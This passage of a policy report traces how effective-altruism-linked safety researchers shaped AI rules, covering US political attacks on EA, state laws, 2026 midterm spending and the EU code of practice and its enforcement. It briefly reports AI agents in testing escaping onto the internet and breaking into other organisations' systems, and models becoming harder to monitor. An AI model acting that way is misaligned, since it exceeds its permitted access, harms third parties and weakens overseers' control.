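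Cruz had practical reasons to leave EA out. The Act applies to foreign principals, and a philosophical movement is not one. His readers had also heard years of argument about censorship and foreign interference, but few would have known what effective altruism was. He could attack a group with deep EA roots without mentioning EA, which suggests that opponents had other arguments available. In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release about the letter, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he also argued that copying European rules would hurt the technology industry in his own state of Texas.

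The letter is also good evidence of the Centre's influence, because Cruz was an opponent. He notes that the Centre had spoken at a Senate forum on AI, that it belonged to the American safety institute's consortium and that NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models cited it several times. He had an interest in exaggerating, but anyone can check the citations. Two years after FTX collapsed, a group with EA roots still had access in Washington, and some of its ideas were appearing in official documents.

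### The campaign against EA, 2025–2026

In late 2025, critics of AI safety advocates began regularly using the link to EA against them. In November, Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025) describes as an alleged $1 billion plot by a network of EA billionaires. The conservative Washington Examiner's *effective altruism* page lists two of the paper's investigations from the same fortnight, one about an EA-linked nonprofit that placed fellows in government and one about a media fellowship funded by technology donors. Politico had covered much the same ground in 2023, but now such reporting was useful to people in the White House.

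A partisan opinion piece from December 2025 in *Big Tent Ideas*, the Daily Caller News Foundation's conservative commentary series, turns an attack on people into an attack on policy. The writer uses the label "EA-inspired rules," so readers learn who wants the rules before they learn what the rules are, and predicts that they would make cloud services more expensive for small businesses and help China.

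Sacks has financial ties of his own through his venture capital firm, which holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. It would be better to judge both Sacks and the researchers by their arguments, but if a grant from Moskovitz is enough to discredit a researcher, Sacks's stakes in AI companies should be enough to discredit him.

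The campaign peaked in September 2026, after a series of warnings about AI. No new scandal in EA set it off. Singer traces it to three events. In July, OpenAI revealed that agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company. In September, an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and three days later Dario Amodei called for slower development. The administration answered within days. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

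Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the armed forces, a charge that is also part of his department's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir and a Trump ally, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The Economist, in an editorial that Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, remarked that critics of AI doomerism found it easier "to play the nerd than the ball", meaning to attack the people rather than their arguments.

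The most detailed attack is a memo that began to circulate inside the White House in the week of 24 September. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, though the press has often called it a White House memo. He claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to some effective altruists' concern about the suffering of farmed animals. The adviser also raised abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, and mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to any of these subjects.

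The memo follows nearly the whole sequence. It documents ties, including the marriage of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, to a man who had run a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. It presents those ties as proof of an ideology, then uses the ideology to dismiss the warnings. The memo cannot show whether anyone then refused to deal with Amodei because of EA.

Curi and Caputo report that months before the memo, some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it. One senior official explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. This is the best evidence that meeting a person with EA ties became politically risky, but the official did not mention EA. Trump's allies also thought that Anthropic employed too many Democrats and strange Californians, and the company had fallen out badly with the administration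 that year. Any of these could explain the officials' advice.

Officials kept talking to Anthropic, whatever they thought of EA. Hindustan Times reports regular calls between the White House and the company's executives about AI risks. Anthropic was also one of the six companies that signed the voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, five days after the memo became public. Its leaders evidently think the EA label is harmful, since Daniela Amodei and her brother have both publicly distanced themselves from it. But the company is too important for the White House to shun it over a label. A junior researcher applying for a government post doesn't have that importance, and if EA stigma keeps such people out, there would be no public record of their rejections.

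Dislike of EA also extends beyond Trump's side. Curi and Caputo quote an unnamed Democratic donor, who has invested in an AI company, calling the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

### What became law and what did not

Safety advocates have done badly in Washington and rather better in the states.

| Measure | Washington | State capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Wide in 2023 and 2024, patchy since 2025 | An AI safety group co-sponsored SB 1047 |
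| Content | Biden's order required developers to share test results | California and New York require safety plans and incident reports |
| Force | Biden's order bound developers, but the accord of 2026 is voluntary | California can fine companies up to $1 million per violation |
| Durability | Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months | The laws stand, but Congress could override them |

Trump repealed Biden's order and also told officials to end the measures that the previous administration had adopted under it (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). He was undoing Biden's work across the whole government at the time, and would probably have undone the AI policy even if nobody had ever heard of EA.

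In September 2025, a year after vetoing California's SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the earlier bill's liability for catastrophes. EA's reputation was no better in 2025 than in 2024, so the milder text is the more likely reason Newsom changed his mind.

New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating a narrower version, and it takes effect in January 2027.

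Illinois followed with SB 315. The approach has therefore spread beyond the two coasts, though only to states that Democrats run.

The industry has responded by asking Congress to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which Cruz had supported, from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the administration published a national framework that asks Congress to override state laws, as Smith (2026) explains in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*. Smith is a critic of the framework, but the arguments she quotes from its supporters don't depend on effective altruism. Cruz warned that regulation would choke innovation, and Sacks said that trying to stop technology was like ordering the tides to stop.

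The White House became more cautious in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding security flaws. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the administration was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Officials had spent months on an order that would put new models through an extended government review. Hindustan Times reports that Sacks got Trump to scrap it in a last-minute call. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, then persuaded him to sign a slimmer version. Later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk spoke to Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and the plan stalled.

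In this account, the opponents of regulation won because they could call the president, so they had little need to discredit anyone. It is also hard to credit safety researchers with the order that survived, because Bessent feared that hackers would use AI to attack the banks, and a Treasury secretary can come to that concern on his own.

The accord of September 2026 asks companies for internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Safety advocates have wanted outside evaluations for years, so they can claim some of its content as a win. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump announced a new federal task force on 4 October, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

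### The 2026 midterms

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Several of Public First's donors are the people Sacks complains about. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and some backers' names come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

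| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Bores primary | About $15 million for him | About $8 million against him |
| Best result | Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel enter Congress | Alex Bores loses |

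Stan cites an independent tracker that found $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the sum of the two groups' figures. Part of the gap is probably spending on other contests, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future put into the Florida governor's race.

Leading the Future's success rate of 85%, compared with Public First's 59%, means little because Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzes federal filings up to late October and shows that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Both networks competed mainly in the primaries.

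The biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He lost even though Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one. The money from Anthropic's side may even have hurt him, though there is no published evidence either way. His defeat doesn't show that voters opposed regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. But other politicians may have concluded that if they write an AI law, someone will spend $8 million to defeat them.

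The victory also lost Leading the Future some of its support. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

In November, Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Two committees linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the industry's largest spending on a competitive race. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that the network's candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina also lost.

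Safety advocates gained allies in Congress. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* says that Public First passed $3 million to a committee supporting him. Rutinel had worked on AI law in Colorado. Public First had also spent more than $1.6 million on the primary campaign of Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. His job gives him a reason to describe them that way, and seven of his group's 17 candidates did not win.

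The campaign against EA reached its height while the public was growing more afraid of AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll. The attacks on EA clearly did not reassure the public. The memo, at least, may not have been meant to, since Curi and Caputo say its author drafted it with Trump in mind.

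Data centres angered many voters, so the election is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI safety, and even weaker evidence of what they thought of EA. In an exit poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote, but the question did not separate objections to a noisy local data centre from fear of an AI catastrophe. By Stan's count, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also attributes the Democrats' victory partly to data centres.

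Living costs and opinions of Trump also drove votes, and Democrats won almost everywhere. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that there were strong national headwinds against Republicans, who lost nearly every statewide race in Texas. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, so AI money was not the only reason she lost. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, which is hard to explain if voters chose candidates for their views on AI.

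The new members of Congress still need Republican votes to pass an AI law, because a Senate bill normally takes 60 votes and the Democrats hold about 56 seats. Even if a bill passed, Trump could veto it. If EA's reputation still hurts an AI law, it will therefore be mostly through a few Republican senators and the president, who heard the September attacks from their own side.

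## The European Union: researchers as authors of the code of practice

The European Commission appointed safety researchers to write the part of the general-purpose AI code of practice on severe risks. No other government seems to have given researchers a comparable role in writing rules it can enforce.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by intended use, so software that ranked job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. A model that can do both jobs has no single intended use, so its developer could have escaped the law. A small company that built a recruitment tool on the model would have had to meet all the obligations itself.

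The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that opened a Brussels office that year, made this point in its August 2021 response to the Commission's consultation. It asked lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems and to make developers consider harm to society as well as to individuals. For example, an app that nudges voters may have almost no effect on any one person but still change the result of an election.

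In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the talks among EU governments, proposed a text that would have exempted general-purpose systems from most duties. France chaired next and reversed course, and in December 2022 the governments agreed to put duties on these systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to have caused the change. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed separate duties for the large models on which other products are built.

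The rules were nearly dropped that November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the largest models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against binding rules. FLI and several rights groups responded with the open letter against relying on voluntary codes. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties in two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

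Both of FLI's requests from 2021 therefore appear in the law. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its preamble mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent. FLI also wanted developers to pay for damage their models cause, but in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw a separate bill on AI liability. La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's main architects, still regret the loss of liability rules.

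FLI's share of the credit is hard to measure. It identified a real gap before most people had heard of it, but academics and rights groups wanted the same change, and after ChatGPT's release few lawmakers needed lobbying to see that general-purpose AI mattered. FLI also runs the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, a popular place to read the law and the code, and a newsletter about both. Anyone can check the texts it reprints against the official ones, but its summaries call for more caution because FLI lobbied for the rules and wants them strictly enforced.

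### Who wrote the code

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but gives few details about how. CSET (2025), the Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, calls these requirements relatively vague. Whoever filled in those details would largely decide what the law meant in practice. The three governments that opposed binding rules in 2023 would have left that to the companies.

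In the summer of 2024 the Commission invited independent experts to apply, and on 30 September it named 13 of them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It said it had looked for expertise, independence, and a balance of gender and geography. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter.

| Safety working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
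|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Samwald is an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna. Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, worked on technology policy at Stanford. Anderljung, whom the Commission made a vice-chair, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the nonprofit that US senator Ted Cruz attacked less than two months later. Some members of the European Parliament also questioned the Commission's choices, but they asked why it had picked people from outside the EU. Anderljung's appointment and Cruz's attack show a clear difference in the access the same institute had in Brussels and Washington.

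The chairs had to take into account the views of nearly 1,000 plenary participants, including companies, academics, rights groups and industry associations, who could comment in writing on each draft. The chairs also held workshops with the companies that develop the models. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

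### Two provisions, draft by draft

The list of systemic risks mattered because every developer of an advanced model would have to study the risks on it, regardless of how dangerous the company thought they were. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft kept discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. By then, automated AI research no longer had its own entry either.

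Under the final list, a developer must always assess four risks: that its model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that people could lose control of it, that it could assist cyberattacks, and that it could manipulate people on a harmful scale. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This is stricter than the third draft's wording, but a company can still look for discrimination and decide that it is not a systemic risk of its model.

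Safety researchers got most of what they wanted here. Loss of control, the danger critics most often dismiss as science fiction, stayed on the mandatory list from the first draft to the last. Rights groups lost the entry they cared about most. The chairs would probably defend this on legal grounds. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they stress that the Act's definition covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and recruitment software discriminated long before such models existed. That reading is reasonable, although the same definition names fundamental rights.

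The researchers conceded on automated AI research, and this may turn out to be the more serious loss. In October 2026 the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific advisers, who discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The developments they discussed are close to the danger that had stopped being a separate item on the list eighteen months earlier.

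The requirement for outside assessment, by contrast, became stronger and then narrower. The first draft called for independent experts to assess risks where appropriate. The third draft required developers to obtain an outside assessment before releasing a model, unless they could show that it was safe enough. The final text still requires outside evaluators, but only to test the model, while the company carries out the wider risk assessment itself. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified.

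The final code gives outsiders more access after a model is released. Developers still write the criteria for selecting independent evaluators, but they must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers may not punish evaluators who follow the rules, and they cannot normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers who have spent years asking companies for this kind of access can now cite the code.

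In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that the AI Act requires the use of outside experts to test a very capable model, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's article on these models requires testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The commissioner was treating the code's clause on outside testing as law, a status the researchers who wrote it could not give it. A company could contest that in court, but her statement is good evidence that the researchers' text shapes what the regulator demands.

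### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold.

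1. The developer tells the Commission that the model meets the threshold and writes a safety framework, which sets out how the company will judge and reduce risks. For each of the four main risks, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and says what safeguards each level would need. It also estimates when it will reach the next one. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.
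2. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks and describes how each could lead to harm.
3. It gathers evidence on each risk from research, past incidents and tests of the model, and then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If they are not, it may not go ahead. It has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.
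5. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong.
6. After release, it monitors the model, reviews its framework at least once a year and reports serious incidents. A serious cybersecurity breach calls for a first report within five days.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must also assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and independently checking that the system works. These assignments give the AI Office someone to question when something goes wrong with a model. The study compares the code's requirements with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

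The largest weakness is that the company decides, in the fourth step, how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues in defense of this arrangement that the company must set its limits in advance, so it can't quietly relax them just before a launch. That helps, but a developer with lax limits could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The public would struggle to notice, since companies have to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. CSET still judged the chapter much more rigorous than what companies were doing in July 2025.

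### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises developers that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance with the Act in other ways. CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a signatory complies. The Commission makes the weaker claim that signatories can show compliance by adhering to the code, so a company that signs the code and then ignores it gains little.

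OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code, and the Commission lists 15 other companies, many of them small European firms. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Musk was FLI's best-known supporter, which may help explain xAI's choice, but the company may just have disliked the copyright chapter more.

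Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, is on the Commission's list of signatories either. The Act binds all of these companies if they offer models in the EU, and CSET expects the code to indicate how much rigour the AI Office will want from companies that comply by other means.

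Frontier developers have widely adopted the chapter, so the researchers' text governs most of the leading American models sold in Europe. But adoption alone doesn't show that the chapter demands something new, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had their own safety frameworks, and companies rarely volunteer for rules they expect to hurt them. CSET's finding that the chapter goes well beyond those companies' existing practice is stronger evidence.

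### Objections from industry, rights groups and Washington

Companies complained mostly about the burden. In early July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral signed the code a few weeks later, so it evidently found the burden bearable or thought refusing would be worse. Google also signed, but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe.

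For the near future, the chairs had a good answer to industry's complaint. They drafted the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, all able to train some of the most expensive models in the world, and smaller firms may report in less detail. They were less sure about later years. As computing power gets cheaper, hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, according to estimates the chairs cited. They urged the Commission to raise or replace the threshold before then. If it doesn't, industry's complaint will become much stronger.

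Civil society groups objected to both the process and the result. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the developers had met the chairs in workshops of their own while most other participants had far less chance to be heard. The complaint is fair, because a rights group without a workshop could not correct what the companies told the chairs, although the chairs did need technical details that only the developers had. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in March 2025, arguing that the third draft rewrote the law by making it optional to consider risks to fundamental rights. The final text partly addressed their objection but left discrimination off the list of risks that developers must assess.

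The American government took up the companies' case. Vice President Vance had attacked Europe's approach to AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and in April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code. President Trump has also threatened tariffs over EU fines on American technology companies. The EU correctly replies that the rules cover any developer that sells in Europe. But The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* observes that they will overwhelmingly apply to foreign companies, because Europe has no developer to match the American and Chinese leaders. The American government can therefore call the rules discriminatory even though the text treats all developers alike.

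None of these objections depended on the drafters' funders or friends. The companies said the code would cost too much, the rights groups said it offered too little protection, and the Americans objected to the burden on their firms. Each had a reason to discredit the drafters and could have cited the documented EA ties of Anderljung's employer and Bengio's institute. They may have thought such an attack would fail in Brussels, or they may have had better arguments. The code came out in July with its safety chapter largely intact.

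### A small unit with large powers

Unit A3 of the AI Office enforces the safety chapter. It supervises OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and any Chinese developer that sells in Europe. The Commission puts the unit's staff at about 40. The Croatian news site tportal, citing a report by Politico, put it at 37 in the summer of 2026, and The Next Web counted 36.

The unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025, so the outsiders wrote and finished the code while the job of enforcing it was vacant. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole AI Office, ran the unit in the meantime. The think tank had asked for scientific talent instead of familiar faces, but in January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecommunications policy and roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

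The unit hired several specialists to work under him. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which discloses that FLI funds its publisher, names three of them. Jan Brauner, the unit's first staff member, had worked at Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute. RAND's EA funding had drawn press coverage in Washington, but there is no sign that it troubled anyone in Brussels when the Commission hired Brauner.

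Pay and nationality rules made hiring harder for the AI Office than reputation did. The office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, while leading companies pay some technical staff millions. It can hire only EU citizens, and the process takes months, during which candidates accept other jobs. At least two people had left for Britain's institute by the autumn of 2025. The post of lead scientific adviser stayed open for more than a year after applications closed, until the Commission chose the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate in the summer of 2026.

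The code's chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament, from across the political groups, told the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Commission has responded in part. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two in 2027. Even if every new post went to the safety unit, the unit would still be more than 20 people short of the chairs' target.

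The Commission makes up some of the shortage with outsiders. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, also retelling Politico, reports that the AI Office has hired leading independent researchers to help with supervision, including specialists from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. OpenAI's researchers also brought METR in to investigate the July hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so it has both worked for the regulator and examined an incident at a company the regulator oversees. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because few groups can do this work, but the Commission would be wise to say how it handles them.

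The AI Act also created a larger group of outside advisers, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026. They can formally warn the AI Office of a systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* calls a "qualified alert". The Commission says that most members work in universities and that it publishes their declarations of interest. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its members include Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung. Jacob Hilton, who has worked at the Alignment Research Center, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing group Apollo Research, are also members. Trump's allies could easily have attacked such a list for its links to effective altruism, but the Commission published it online.

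### Information requests, but no fine so far

The general-purpose rules took effect in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only talk to companies about them. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, test models, order safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

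The AI Office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the office very cooperative until then. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks.

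The first set of questions reads almost like a summary of the safety chapter, which shows how closely enforcement follows the researchers' text. The timing had more to do with the summer's accidents. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that officials asked how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

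Some headlines have overstated how far EU enforcement has gone. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said much the same. But on 9 November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step. By early December nobody had reported a formal investigation or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for an EU case, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence about whether one will come.

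A harder problem is that the worst incidents happened during testing. Benifei and three colleagues argue that the Act does not apply to research and testing, which leaves people in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the office won't apply the rules to the test phase, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading would cover Hugging Face, but it would let the regulator act only after the damage, and a company may well challenge it.

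The code goes further. Its signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and loss of control is on the mandatory list of risks. The researchers had written the right duty for the accident that later happened, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, but that didn't prevent the accident. Companies reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said that Brussels had learned of some from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

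Access to models is another weak point. The American government had tightly restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos outside the United States, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test the model. The code promises outside evaluators access to versions on the market, so it is least useful when a company or a foreign government holds a model back. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and it told reporters that it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control.

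Three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have asked EU leaders to go further. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves. They want the AI Office to be able to check claims about test results and computing power, and to use everything from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The request is sensible, but 37 officials could not check many such claims.

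American pressure could still make the Commission hesitate before the first AI fine, but there is some evidence that it won't. In July 2026, despite Trump's earlier threats, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the power of large technology platforms. An AI case would be riskier, because the Commission would have to defend new rules, partly built on a voluntary code, against companies that the White House wants to win a race with China.

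### What the Omnibus delayed and what it left alone

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, was the best chance to weaken the rules from inside the EU. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and the AI Office received its enforcement powers on schedule.

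The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the means to comply. High-risk systems depend on technical standards, which specify what a manufacturer must test, and on organisations that can certify the results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal tied the delay to whether these were ready. For general-purpose models, the code had supplied the missing detail since July 2025. The researchers finished it two months late but a year before enforcement, which removed the best argument for another postponement.

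Politics probably mattered too. The high-risk rules affect many European companies and public bodies, which can complain to their own governments, so delaying those rules pleased voters and businesses at home. The systemic-risk rules affect perhaps a dozen developers, most of them American, and delaying them would mainly have helped OpenAI and Google. If pressure from Washington had driven the Omnibus, the general-purpose rules should have been among the first cut. Instead, the package gave the AI Office a more central role in enforcing them, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* notes.

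Rights groups fared worse than safety researchers. AlgorithmWatch has campaigned for fundamental rights impact assessments, but these belong to the delayed part of the law, and some organisations that use high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to carry them out. Campaigners did gain a ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

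The safety chapter has therefore survived a letter from the American government, a campaign by European companies and a round of deregulation in Brussels. It has not yet been through a change of Commission, which will follow the European Parliament election due in 2029. A Commission less friendly to the chapter could weaken it without repealing anything, by leaving posts in the safety unit empty or letting the code go out of date. The chairs asked for a review about every two years, so the first would be due in the summer of 2027.

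## The International AI Safety Report: influence through a scientific assessment

The International AI Safety Report reaches many more governments than the EU's code of practice, but it doesn't oblige any of them to act. It reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code, has chaired the report from the start.

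### How the report is made

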